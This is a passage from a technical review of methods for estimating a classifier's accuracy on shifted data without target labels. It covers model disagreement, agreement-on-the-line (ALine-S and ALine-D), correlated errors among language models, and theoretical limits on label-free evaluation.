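### Accuracy on shifted data

Jiang and colleagues ran a first test on shifted data with PACS, which contains photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to the error on all but three combinations of source and target: photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs. For networks with random starting weights, disagreement often matched the error less closely, although pretraining might be expected to make two networks more alike.

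Garg and colleagues included disagreement in their larger comparison, training two networks on the same source data with different random seeds. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of the accuracy estimates from disagreement, and from average confidence and ATC after temperature scaling. Scaling does not affect disagreement.

| Target domains | Disagreement | Average confidence | ATC |
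|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.23 | 6.02 | 0.80 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, corrupted | 5.41 | 13.35 | 2.68 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 6.55 | 11.91 | 3.87 |
| Satellite images | 5.74 | 12.84 | 2.72 |
| 13 broad classes, new kinds of object | 20.61 | 21.64 | 6.63 |
| Digits from other collections | 24.42 | 14.81 | 3.50 |
| Online comments | 16.65 | 11.03 | 7.14 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.87 | 2.38 | 1.59 |

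Disagreement was about twice as accurate as average confidence on corrupted photographs and satellite images, but much worse on the two text datasets and the digits. Its error on Amazon reviews was 17.87 points. ATC was more accurate than disagreement in every comparison and needed one trained model instead of two.

Star ratings may be especially hard for this method. Customers who write similar reviews can give different ratings, so two runs of a network may agree on four stars for a review whose writer gave five. Both runs also started from the same pretrained language model, which may have led them to make similar mistakes, though the PACS results suggest that pretraining doesn't always spoil the estimate.

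### Solving for each model's accuracy

With three or more models, the user can estimate each one's accuracy separately. Suppose that every question has two possible answers and that model i is right with probability a_i, whichever answer is correct. If the models make their errors independently, models i and j agree with probability

g_ij = a_i a_j + (1 − a_i)(1 − a_j)

Writing s_i for 2a_i − 1 turns this into 2g_ij − 1 = s_i s_j. Three models give three such equations, and combining them isolates one model:

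s_1² = (2g_12 − 1)(2g_13 − 1) / (2g_23 − 1)

If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the questions, then s_1² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. This gives s_1 = 0.8 and an accuracy of 90% for the first model. The other two models have accuracies of 80% and 70%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the user must also assume that most of the models are better than chance.

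Dawid and Skene published the classical version of this idea in 1979, for human observers with unknown error rates. Their method estimates the right answers and the error rates together. It starts from a guess about each observer's reliability and calculates the probability of each possible answer. It then re-estimates each observer's reliability from those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Platanios and colleagues start from agreement rates, as in the equations above, while Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2015) use the covariances between classifiers' answers.

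*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) adapts Dawid and Skene's method to language models. The paper proves that, with three or more possible answers, the models' joint answers determine every model's accuracy, even if all the models do worse than chance. The proof requires at least three models whose accuracy differs from chance, and assumes that each model's accuracy is the same on every question and that its errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers.

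The basic versions of all these methods assume that errors are independent, meaning that once the right answer is fixed, a mistake by one model doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Platanios and colleagues also allow some dependence, but only by making other assumptions. When models share errors, they agree more often, and the basic equations overestimate their accuracy. Suppose three models are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. All three are wrong together on 10% of the questions, and their errors are independent on the rest. Each pair then agrees on about 82% of the questions, and the equations estimate each model's accuracy at 90%.

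### Shared errors among language models

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, HELM, and measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two wrong models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The models agreed substantially more often, and two related Llama models did so 97% of the time.

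Pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors, so replacing weak models with better ones may leave a larger share of the remaining errors that disagreement can't reveal. Having the same developer added about 7 percentage points to the match rate on the first leaderboard and 2 on HELM. Choosing models from different developers may therefore help a little, but Rozza and colleagues found no such benefit among nine small models. When two of those models were wrong on the same question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time if they came from the same family of pretrained models and 44% if they did not. Both rates were 10 to 12 points higher than independent errors would produce.

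The rate was much higher in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and that option was often a plausible one. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

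Models also share errors when there is no list of options to choose from. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the probabilities that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini gave to the outcomes of 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers may have leaked into the training data left the average almost unchanged, at 0.78.

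The number of hidden errors depends on both these match rates and how often two models are wrong on the same question. If both are wrong on 10% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 87% of those, their agreement hides errors on 8.7% of all questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures both factors together by sampling each model's answer five times per question on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and counting the pairings in which both models give the same wrong answer.

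### Correct rankings, wrong levels

Rozza and colleagues tested how well agreement between models predicts their accuracy, using 1,440 multiple-choice questions and nine models with up to 3 billion parameters each. They ran two estimators proposed by Ai and colleagues, neither of which used labels. The first fits the models' accuracies to a table of how often each pair gives each combination of answers. The second combines the models' answers into one answer per question and estimates each model's accuracy as its rate of agreement with those combined answers.

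Both estimators ranked the models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97 between estimated and true accuracy. But both overestimated every model's accuracy, the first by 14 percentage points on average and the second by 10. Mistakes shared between models would push the estimates up in this way, though the experiment did not isolate the cause. With a bias of this size, a model that is right 75% of the time would receive an estimate of 85% to 89%.

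A correct ranking is enough to choose which of the nine models to use, but setting a cutoff also requires accurate error estimates. If a method underestimated the error among answered questions by the same 10 to 14 points, a cutoff with a predicted selective risk of 5% would have an actual risk of 15% to 19%. The experiment did not measure the bias separately for high-scoring answers, so it could be smaller or larger among them.

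Rozza and colleagues' method, the jury, combines the nine models' answers using weights inferred from agreement between the models. On the full set of 1,560 questions, which adds arithmetic problems, it was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the best single model and 63.0% for a simple majority vote. Weights fitted with labels did no better, at 76.2%. This is good evidence that agreement can show which models to trust. But the jury's average confidence in its answers was 99.1%, so a user who read it as a probability would accept nearly every answer. Rozza and colleagues state that the confidence must be recalibrated before anyone uses it as a score.

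The estimates can also fail completely. When each model gave a single answer per question, the calculation had a second solution that assigned very low reliabilities to the strongest models and was right only about 9% of the time. This solution fitted the unlabeled answers better than the useful one, so a good fit does not show that the estimated accuracies are right. The calculation reached the useful solution only because of where it started. With eight sampled answers per model, Rozza and colleagues found no wrong solution that fitted better.

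*Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (Chen, Yin and Tsang, 2025) compared the labels that a language model gave to texts with those of a small "student" model. The student labels each text by its similarity to a few user-labeled examples, so the method still needs some labels. For each of four language models, the ratio of agreements to disagreements correlated with accuracy across ten datasets, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.93. The model with the highest ratio was the most accurate on six of the ten datasets, and was up to 7.8 points less accurate than the best model on the others. The ratio is not an estimate of accuracy and can be greater than 1.

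*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) reports the closest relation between agreement and accuracy. Three language models inferred people's race, religious sect or caste from their names in eight settings. In the table, agreement is averaged over the three pairs of models and accuracy over the three models.

| Setting | Agreement | Accuracy | Difference |
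|---|---|---|---|
| US elected officials, race | 90.4% | 86.4% | +4.0 |
| North Carolina, race | 87.2% | 78.4% | +8.8 |
| Florida, race | 86.4% | 75.2% | +11.2 |
| Alabama, race | 85.7% | 73.4% | +12.3 |
| South Carolina, race | 84.9% | 70.8% | +14.1 |
| Lebanon, sect | 58.5% | 48.3% | +10.2 |
| Bihar, caste | 46.6% | 58.2% | −11.6 |
| Rajasthan, caste | 30.7% | 35.0% | −4.3 |

The rank correlation is 0.98, and only Lebanon and Bihar are out of order. Dasanaike recommends using agreement as an early sign of whether a task is feasible, and the results support this. As an estimate of accuracy, agreement is off by almost 10 points on average, too high in six settings and too low in two.

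The difference between agreement and accuracy changes sign between settings, so a user cannot measure it in one setting and subtract it in another. In North Carolina, agreement is 8.8 points higher than accuracy. Subtracting 8.8 points from agreement in Bihar would give an estimate of 37.8%, about 20 points below the true accuracy. Agreement-on-the-line instead assumes that agreement and accuracy change together across many models.

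## The case for extrapolating from agreement in two domains

On the source domain, the user can use labels to measure both the models' accuracy and their agreement. The user can also measure agreement on the new domain, where there are no labels. If agreement and accuracy change in the same way between domains, the user can estimate accuracy on the new domain by applying the change in agreement to the source accuracy. This approach requires a regular pattern across many models trained for the same task, but not calibrated scores or independent errors.

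### Accuracy on a line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them on source and target domains. They plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line, a pattern they call accuracy-on-the-line. The line was often well below the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal.

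The line is straightest after a probit transform. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that lies below z. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the z for which Φ(z) = p. The probits of 50%, 80%, 90% and 99% are 0, 0.84, 1.28 and 2.33. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but its probit has no upper limit, so a straight line in probits never predicts an accuracy above 100%. The transform also stretches differences near 100%. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.13 to the probit, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.36.

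With slope a and intercept b, the line is

Φ⁻¹(A_T) = a · Φ⁻¹(A_S) + b

The line explained 99.5% of the variation in target probits for 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of similar photographs. The figure was 99.6% for 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNet-V2, a similar re-collection, and 98.4% for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. On CIFAR-10, nearest-neighbor methods and other older classifiers fell on the same line as neural networks. Longer training, more data or different settings moved a model along the line but not off it.

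Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple case. Suppose a linear classifier turns each input into one number and answers "yes" if that number is positive. The numbers follow a bell curve with mean d and standard deviation s for inputs whose right answer is "yes", and its mirror image for inputs whose right answer is "no". The classifier is then right with probability Φ(d/s), so the probit of its accuracy is d/s. If the shift multiplies d by m and s by k for every classifier, the new probit is (m/k)(d/s), so plotting target probit against source probit puts all linear classifiers on one line with slope m/k. With m = 0.7 and k = 1, a classifier with 90% accuracy on the source has about 81.5% on the target.

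The explanation requires the same m and k for every classifier. Adding equally strong random noise to every pixel violates this, because natural images vary much more in some directions than in others, and the noise hurts some classifiers more than others. On CIFAR-10 with such noise, R² was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose to 0.93.

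A user could predict any new model's target accuracy from this line, but fitting the line requires other models' target accuracies, and therefore target labels.

### Agreement on nearly the same line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to fit the line without target labels. Using hundreds of neural networks and more than 20 shifts, they measured how often pairs of networks agreed on the source and on the target, then plotted the probits of the two rates. Agreement followed a line closely when accuracy did, and only then, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept. Neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely on tissue images from a new hospital (Camelyon17) or wildlife photographs from new cameras (iWildCam).

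The table gives the slope and intercept of both lines for six shifts. The last column gives each line's prediction for a model with 90% accuracy on the source.

| Target domain | Accuracy line | Agreement line | Target accuracy from each line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842, −0.216 | 0.857, −0.205 | 80.6%, 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.839, −0.226 | 75.7%, 80.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946, −0.309 | 0.972, −0.274 | 81.7%, 83.4% |
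| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834, −0.228 | 0.870, −0.239 | 80.0%, 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762, −0.289 | 0.766, −0.266 | 75.4%, 76.3% |
| Satellite images | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.954, −0.121 | 85.5%, 86.5% |

The two lines differ by about a point or less in four rows. They differ by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10.2, another re-collection of CIFAR-10 and the only one of the six shifts where Baek and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in slope. At this source accuracy, the agreement line gives the higher result in every row, so a user who relied on it would be slightly too optimistic each time.

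The match does not follow from the earlier finding that disagreement often equals error, because that finding concerns networks with the same design, trained in the same way. Baek and colleagues paired networks with different designs, and networks saved at different points in one training run. Agreement often differed from accuracy on both domains, yet the points still fell on the line, even for pairs of inaccurate networks. Other types of model, such as random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers, followed the same accuracy line as the networks on foggy images, but their agreement followed a different line.

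### ALine-S and ALine-D

Baek and colleagues turn the pattern into two algorithms. Both need labeled source examples, unlabeled target inputs and a set of models whose source accuracies vary enough to fit a line. The simpler one, ALine-S, works as follows:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on the labeled source examples.
2. For every pair of models, measure the agreement rate on the source and on the target, and take the probits of both.
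3. Fit a line through these points by least squares to get a and b.
4. Apply the line to the probit of each model's source accuracy, and convert the result back to a percentage with Φ.

Suppose the agreement rates give a slope of 0.84 and an intercept of −0.22. If a model has 90% accuracy on the source, the probit of its accuracy is 1.28, so the predicted probit on the target is 0.84 × 1.28 − 0.22 = 0.86. The predicted target accuracy is therefore Φ(0.86), or about 80%.

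ALine-S gives the same prediction to any two models with the same source accuracy, even if one of them agrees much less with the other models on the target. ALine-D also uses each model's own agreement rates. For models i and j, let u_i and u_j be the unknown probits of their target accuracies, v_i and v_j the known probits of their source accuracies, and g_S and g_T the probits of their agreement on the source and target. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, subtracting one equation from the other removes the intercept:

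(u_i + u_j)/2 = g_T + a · [(v_i + v_j)/2 − g_S]

The user can calculate everything on the right side of the equation. Each pair of models gives one such equation, and ALine-D finds the values of u that best fit all the equations by least squares. Two models give one equation with two unknowns, so the method needs at least three models. Ten models give 45 equations for ten unknowns.

In an invented example, models 1 and 2 have source accuracies of 90% and 86%, and agree on 85% of source inputs and 75% of target inputs. The probits of their source accuracies average 1.18, and the probits of their source and target agreement are 1.04 and 0.67. With a slope of 0.84, the right side is 0.67 + 0.84 × (1.18 − 1.04), or about 0.80. Suppose the same calculation gives 0.70 for models 1 and 3 and 0.60 for models 2 and 3. Then u_1 = 0.80 + 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.90, so model 1's predicted accuracy is about 82%.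 The probits for models 2 and 3 are 0.70 and 0.50, which give predicted accuracies of about 76% and 69%.

The equation also shows how ALine-D improves on plain disagreement. The term in brackets is the difference between accuracy and agreement on the source. If it is zero, the target accuracy equals the target agreement, as Jiang and colleagues' result would suggest. Otherwise, ALine-D multiplies the difference by the slope and adds the result to the target agreement. It can therefore correct for shared errors, but only if they affect agreement on the target in the same way as on the source.

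### Accuracy of the estimates

Baek and colleagues compared these algorithms with ATC and plain disagreement on eight shifts where the linear relationship holds. They used 50 ready-made models for ImageNet, 36 of their own for microscope images of cells, and more than 150 for each of the other shifts. For ATC, they used negative entropy and took the better of the results with and without temperature scaling. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points.

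| Target domain | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Plain disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 5.42 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 3.47 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 1.32 | 1.97 | 1.31 | 2.57 |
| CIFAR-10, altered color saturation | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 4.14 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 8.99 |
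| Cells, new laboratory batches | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 8.69 |

ALine-D's error averages 1.5 points over the eight rows, against 5.7 for plain disagreement, so using the source domain removes about three quarters of the error. This is strong evidence that the change in agreement is more informative than its level. ALine-D's advantage over ATC, which averages 1.9 points, is much smaller and comes mostly from the cell images. Without them, ALine-D averages 1.65 and ATC 1.72.

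The averages obscure the fact that ATC generally could not predict accuracy well for models that performed poorly on the target, while ALine-D's estimates were about as accurate for weak models as for strong ones. This difference matters to a user who needs to find out whether a model has failed on the new domain. ATC uses only the scores of the model being evaluated, while ALine-D also uses other models' answers.

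The method does not require hundreds of models. On ImageNet-V2, the error was about 2.5 points with very small sets of models. On foggy images, it was below 1.8 points even with the smallest sets and did not fall as the set grew. Baek and colleagues also tried saving copies of one network as it trained and treating them as separate models, which takes less compute. The average error was then 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2, somewhat higher than with independently trained networks.

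*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten estimators on a wider range of shifts, using 29 target datasets and 1,444 models. It measured how well each estimator ranked the models by target accuracy. The agreement method's rank correlation was above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, compared with 19 for ATC. It reached 0.99 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.82 on online comments. On chest X-rays from a patient group that the models handled poorly, it was −0.53, so the method tended to rank the worse models higher. These results support the method on many shifts but do not show how large its errors are.

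### Why the lines match, and when they do not

Researchers have a better explanation for the accuracy line than for its match with agreement. Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, start from the observation that models agree more often than their accuracies alone would imply. They prove that accuracies must then follow an approximate line unless the shift is large. Similar errors therefore help explain the accuracy line, but they do not guarantee that agreement will follow it.

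In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) study the match in a simplified network whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training sets only the second. The network predicts a number, so they measure disagreement as the average squared difference between two networks' predictions. They prove that disagreement and error follow lines with the same slope when the networks are trained without regularization and have more random features than training examples. The result holds for networks with different first layers, whether or not they share training data.

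The intercepts of the two lines can differ even in this simple model. A user who took both the slope and the intercept from the disagreement line would then misestimate the error. The linear relation also disappears when the two networks share a first layer and differ only in their training data, or when there are fewer features than examples. The theory supports part of the pattern Baek and colleagues observed, under conditions a user may not meet.

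Disagreement also does not depend on the correct labels, so pure concept shift leaves it unchanged however far accuracy falls. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, disagreement followed a line on all three image datasets, while error followed no clear line on two of them. This contradicts the view that the two lines always appear together or not at all, although the experiments used simplified networks rather than the fully trained ones that Baek and colleagues studied.

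The accuracy line can even slope downward. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant input features, can make source and target accuracy negatively correlated. A model that fits these labels may use features that do little harm on the source but cause errors on the target. The most accurate model on the source could then be one of the worst on the target.

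Sometimes the user can restore the line by changing the models. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports results for networks adjusted on unlabeled target inputs, for example by recalculating the averages used to normalize their internal signals. On CIFAR-10 with random pixel noise, R² rose from below 0.4 to almost 1 for both accuracy and agreement, and the estimation error fell from more than 10 points to 2.3. Averaged over all CIFAR-10 corruptions, ALine-D's error fell from 5.87 points to 0.77 with one common adaptation method. On corrupted ImageNet images, it fell only from 5.95 to 4.57.

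The explanation fits the theory of Miller and colleagues. Before adaptation, the noise changed the directions in which the classes differed inside the network. After adaptation, those directions were almost the same as on the source, and only the scale had changed. Adaptation worked less well when it changed only the final layer. The estimates apply to the adapted network, whose answers and scores can differ from the original's, so the user would have to deploy the adapted version.

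### Lightly fine-tuned foundation models

Baek and colleagues mostly studied networks that had trained for a long time on the source data, whereas developers now usually fine-tune a foundation model briefly. Several fine-tuned copies of one model start from the same weights and may make nearly the same mistakes on a new domain. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% but the copies still agree on more than 90% of inputs, the agreement line will stay close to the diagonal, and ALine-S will predict almost no loss of accuracy.

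Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested three ways of making the copies more diverse. They gave each copy a different random head (the final layer, which turns the model's internal features into an answer), showed it the training data in a different order, or trained it on a different random 10% of the data. They also varied the length of training so that the copies had different source accuracies.

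The table gives ALine-D's average error for each kind of variation. For images, training changed only the head of a CLIP model. For text, it changed all the weights of two small language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M. The question-answering models trained on Wikipedia passages and then answered questions about Amazon reviews and Reddit posts. In the last column, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another.

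| Variation | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Amazon questions | Reddit questions | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 14.64% | 6.34% | 3.48% | 11.70% |
| Data order | 37.01% | 10.30% | 9.59% | 15.40% |
| Data subsets | 35.85% | 16.21% | 13.94% | 15.50% |

These errors are percentages of the true value. If true accuracy is 50%, an error of 14.64% is about 7 percentage points, and one of 37.01% is about 19. Only random heads reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two kinds of variation, the agreement line was steeper and closer to the diagonal, as one would expect if the copies shared their new mistakes.

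A possible reason is that short training leaves some of the head's random weights almost unchanged, because they matter little on the source. Those weights can still affect answers on the target, where the inputs have different features. Saxena and colleagues give no theory for the effect. However, they found that all three kinds of variation worked for an image network trained from scratch for up to 200 passes through the data, which supports light fine-tuning as the cause of the problem.

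The advantage of random heads was less consistent in further tests. When fine-tuning changed all of CLIP's weights, random heads still gave the lowest error, but it was 29.37%, compared with 33.57% for data subsets and 69.98% for data order. When fine-tuning changed only GPT2-Medium's head, data subsets gave a slightly lower error on sentence pairs than random heads (5.3% against 5.9%). Random heads are a sensible default, but they do not guarantee a good estimate.

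Saxena and colleagues also combined models from different families, including GPT2, OPT and Llama 2, after fine-tuning all of them on the same task. These language models shared one accuracy line, and their agreement followed it, even though they had different training data, which can put image models on different lines.

The resulting estimates of F1 for question answering were accurate. F1 measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one. To measure agreement, Saxena and colleagues treated one model's answer as correct and scored the other against it. ALine-D's error was 3.61% on both Amazon and Reddit questions, while ATC's was 24.35% on Amazon and 19.06% on Reddit. On *New York Times* articles, ALine-D's error was 1.64% and ATC's was 4.01%. On new Wikipedia articles, ALine-D's error was 6.33% and ATC's was 5.18%. The comparison is not exact, because ATC cannot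 predict F1 and instead estimated the share of answers that matched exactly.

These results leave out 12 shifts, mostly to noisy or blurred images, on which agreement followed a line less closely, with an R² of 0.95 or below. ATC was more accurate than ALine-D on 11 of them. On ImageNet images with random noise, ALine-D's error was 50.10% and ATC's was 13.21%. On blurred CIFAR-100 images, ALine-D was off by 66.03%, even though agreement still had an R² of 0.93. Baek and colleagues had earlier found ALine-D more accurate than ATC even on their two shifts without a clear line, but that advantage did not carry over to these fine-tuned models.

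### Prompted and generative language models

The evidence is more limited for models that write their own answers. Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2 to generate answers to the same kinds of questions instead of selecting words from the passage. They used random starting values for the weights added in fine-tuning in place of random heads, and all three kinds of variation worked. On Amazon questions, the ALine-S estimates were off by 3.0 to 3.5 points of F1. They suggest that generation makes the copies more diverse because each copy can choose from the whole vocabulary at each step. They did not test long answers.

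Many users only prompt a language model and never fine-tune it. In the one direct test of this setting, Saxena and colleagues took copies of OLMo, a language model with 7 billion parameters, from different points in its original training and tested them without fine-tuning. Neither F1 nor agreement followed a clear line between the source and target questions. No test of the agreement line on prompted models appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, so its performance on current models is unknown.

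Two recent studies use related ideas but do not fill this gap. *Operadic consistency* (2026) fits a line relating models' accuracy to the consistency of their answers to multi-step reasoning questions. In tests on 12 language models and four datasets, the line predicted the accuracy of a model left out of the fit to within 3.0 points on average. The new model's answers do not have to be labeled, but fitting the line requires the accuracies of the other 11 models on the same dataset. The method therefore helps a user who has already scored some models on labeled target data and wants to add another.

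The other study, Dasanaike's test of three prompted models, found a close relation between agreement and accuracy across settings, whereas agreement-on-the-line compares many models across two domains. The results also show how agreement-on-the-line could fail. If agreement and accuracy follow the same rising line, whichever is higher on the source must also be higher on the target. The order differed between North Carolina and Bihar, so no such line connects the two. However, moving from race to caste is a larger change than the shifts on which the method has worked.

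## The case for stated assumptions and error bounds

Every estimate described so far assumes that something stays the same between the source and the target, and a user without target labels cannot check that assumption. If it fails, a researcher comparing estimators records a larger average error, but a user who has set a cutoff from the estimate keeps giving out wrong answers until somebody labels some target data.

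The same source examples and unlabeled target inputs can be consistent with very different error rates, which is the main argument for stating the assumption first or calculating only an upper limit on the error.

### Two error rates from the same data

In a simple example, a task has two possible inputs, a and b, and two classes, 0 and 1, that are equally common on the source. Input a occurs in 90% of class 0 examples and 20% of class 1 examples, and the rest are b. The model answers 0 on a and 1 on b. Out of 1,000 source examples, it makes 100 errors on a and 50 on b, an error rate of 15%. It is right on 81.8% of the a inputs and 88.9% of the b inputs, so if it is calibrated, it is more confident on b.

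On the target, a makes up 76% of the inputs. The user can see this change but not what caused it.

One possible cause is label shift, in which class 0 has become more common but a still occurs in 90% of class 0 and 20% of class 1. If π is the new share of class 0, then 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.76, which gives π = 0.8. Out of 1,000 target inputs, 800 are class 0 and 200 are class 1. The model misclassifies the 80 class 0 inputs that are b and the 40 class 1 inputs that are a, for an error rate of 12.0%.

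The other possible cause is covariate shift. Input a may have become more common while the class probabilities for each input stayed the same. In that case, the model gets 18.2% of the 760 a inputs and 11.1% of the 240 b inputs wrong, which is about 165 errors in 1,000 inputs, or 16.5%.

| | Source | Target, label shift | Target, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input a, class 0 (right) | 450 | 720 | 622 |
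| Input a, class 1 (wrong) | 100 | 40 | 138 |
| Input b, class 0 (wrong) | 50 | 80 | 27 |
| Input b, class 1 (right) | 400 | 160 | 213 |
| Overall error | 15.0% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Selective risk when answering only on b | 11.1% | 33.3% | 11.1% |

With a cutoff between the two confidence scores, the model answers only on b. For a target error rate of 15%, this cutoff is safe under covariate shift, but under label shift the selective risk is more than twice the target. The overall error is misleading here because it is lower under label shift, even though the selective risk is higher.

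More unlabeled inputs would not show which case holds, since the share of a is 76% in both. Running other models would not help either. Their answers and scores depend only on the inputs, so their agreement with the first model is also the same in both cases.

An estimator can still return a number, but the number depends on an assumption the user may not have noticed. Average confidence gives an accuracy of 0.76 × 81.8% + 0.24 × 88.9% = 83.5%, which is the accuracy under covariate shift. Confidence optimal transport, which assumes that the two classes are still equally common, gives an error rate of 33.0%, or an accuracy of 67.0%.

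### Why the data do not determine accuracy

Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Suppose the user knows the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly. The user can then determine the target accuracy of every classifier if and only if this knowledge and the assumptions about the shift allow just one p_T(y | x), the probability of each label given a target input.

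If only one p_T(y | x) is possible, it determines the error rate, which is the average, over target inputs, of the probability that the label differs from the classifier's answer. For the converse, suppose there are two classes and two versions of p_T(y | x), p and p′, that both fit everything the user knows.

1. The two versions differ on some inputs that occur on the target.
2. Build a classifier that answers 0 wherever p makes class 1 more likely than p′ does, and 1 wherever p makes it less likely.
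3. On each of these inputs, the classifier is more likely to be wrong under p than under p′.
4. On all other inputs the versions match, so the chance of an error is the same.
5. The classifier's error rate is therefore higher under p. The user has the same data in both cases, so no method can give the right error rate in both.

In the two-input example, class 1 is more likely under covariate shift than under label shift for both input a (18.2% versus 5.3%) and input b (88.9% versus 66.7%). The classifier in the proof would therefore always answer 0, with an error rate of 35.2% under covariate shift and 20.0% under label shift.

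The proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the two versions, which limits what it shows about an existing model. In the example, the original model makes 98 more errors on a under covariate shift than under label shift, but 53 fewer on b, so its overall error rates differ by only 4.5 points. With other numbers, the differences could cancel completely. Garg and colleagues claim that the two error rates differ for every classifier in a similar example with bell curves, but their derivation has a sign error that hides this cancellation.

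The theorem is therefore compatible with estimators' good results on ordinary trained models. However, a user who sets a cutoff benefits less from such cancellation. If the model answers only on b, its errors on a no longer offset anything.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a related result for sets of labels that should include the correct one at a chosen rate for each class. If nothing links the source to the target, the unlabeled inputs do not restrict p_T(y | x). The paper also reports thresholds that failed on data from a different sensor, and notes that these failures do not identify which kind of shift caused them.

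### Evaluability

*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) studies a related problem in which the domain stays the same, but the developer may have trained the model on the test questions. The evaluator has a sample of questions with correct answers and can see the model's answers to them, but knows nothing about how the developer trained the model, which may have memorized the sample.

Talwar proves that accurate evaluation is possible in this setting only if a limited number of inputs account for nearly all of the distribution. Suppose two models are both right on every question in the sample, but on all other questions one is always right and the other is always wrong. The evaluator sees the same results from both, so the estimate for at least one of them must be off by at least half the probability of meeting a question outside the sample.

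Some real inputs are this concentrated. In 4.2 billion words from Reddit, 10,000 of the 3.46 million distinct words account for nearly 93% of the text. But whole questions repeat much less often than single words. Concentration also does not solve the problem of a new domain, since the earlier example has only two inputs and its target error is still unknown.

Talwar then lets the evaluator query the model on any number of fresh unlabeled inputs. The evaluator's error still cannot shrink to zero unless the labeled sample determines the right label for every other input. Suppose that several labeling rules fit the sample and that the model follows one of them exactly. The model makes no errors if that rule is the true one and some errors if another is, but its answers to the unlabeled inputs are the same in both cases.

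Queries on unlabeled inputs help when the evaluator knows that the true rule belongs to a narrow family. One such family is the parity functions, which label a string of d bits by whether a fixed but unknown subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones. Talwar shows that, for certain distributions of strings, the evaluator has enough data if the numbers of labeled and unlabeled examples are each roughly proportional to d.

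The theory also covers abstention, since one of Talwar's measures counts only the errors a model makes when it does not abstain. This is the numerator of selective risk.

Talwar distinguishes weak from strong evaluation. A weak evaluator gives an accurate estimate if its assumption about the data is true. A strong evaluator does this too, and its estimate is a valid upper limit on the error when the assumption is false. The estimators in the earlier sections are weak in this sense. If one of them predicts 95% accuracy, either the model is about that accurate or the assumption has failed.

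Garg and colleagues' result implies that no strong evaluator is useful on a new domain, though a user setting a cutoff would prefer one. If p_T(y | x) can be anything, the model could be wrong on every target input, so the only upper bound on its error rate that always holds is 100%. Any upper bound below 100% requires an assumption about the shift.

### Reweighting under a stated assumption

Once the user states which kind of shift has occurred, the labeled source examples can be enough to recover the target error. The method is to give each example a weight w that makes the source resemble the target:

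- Under covariate shift, w = p_T(x) / p_S(x).
- Under label shift, w = p_T(y) / p_S(y).

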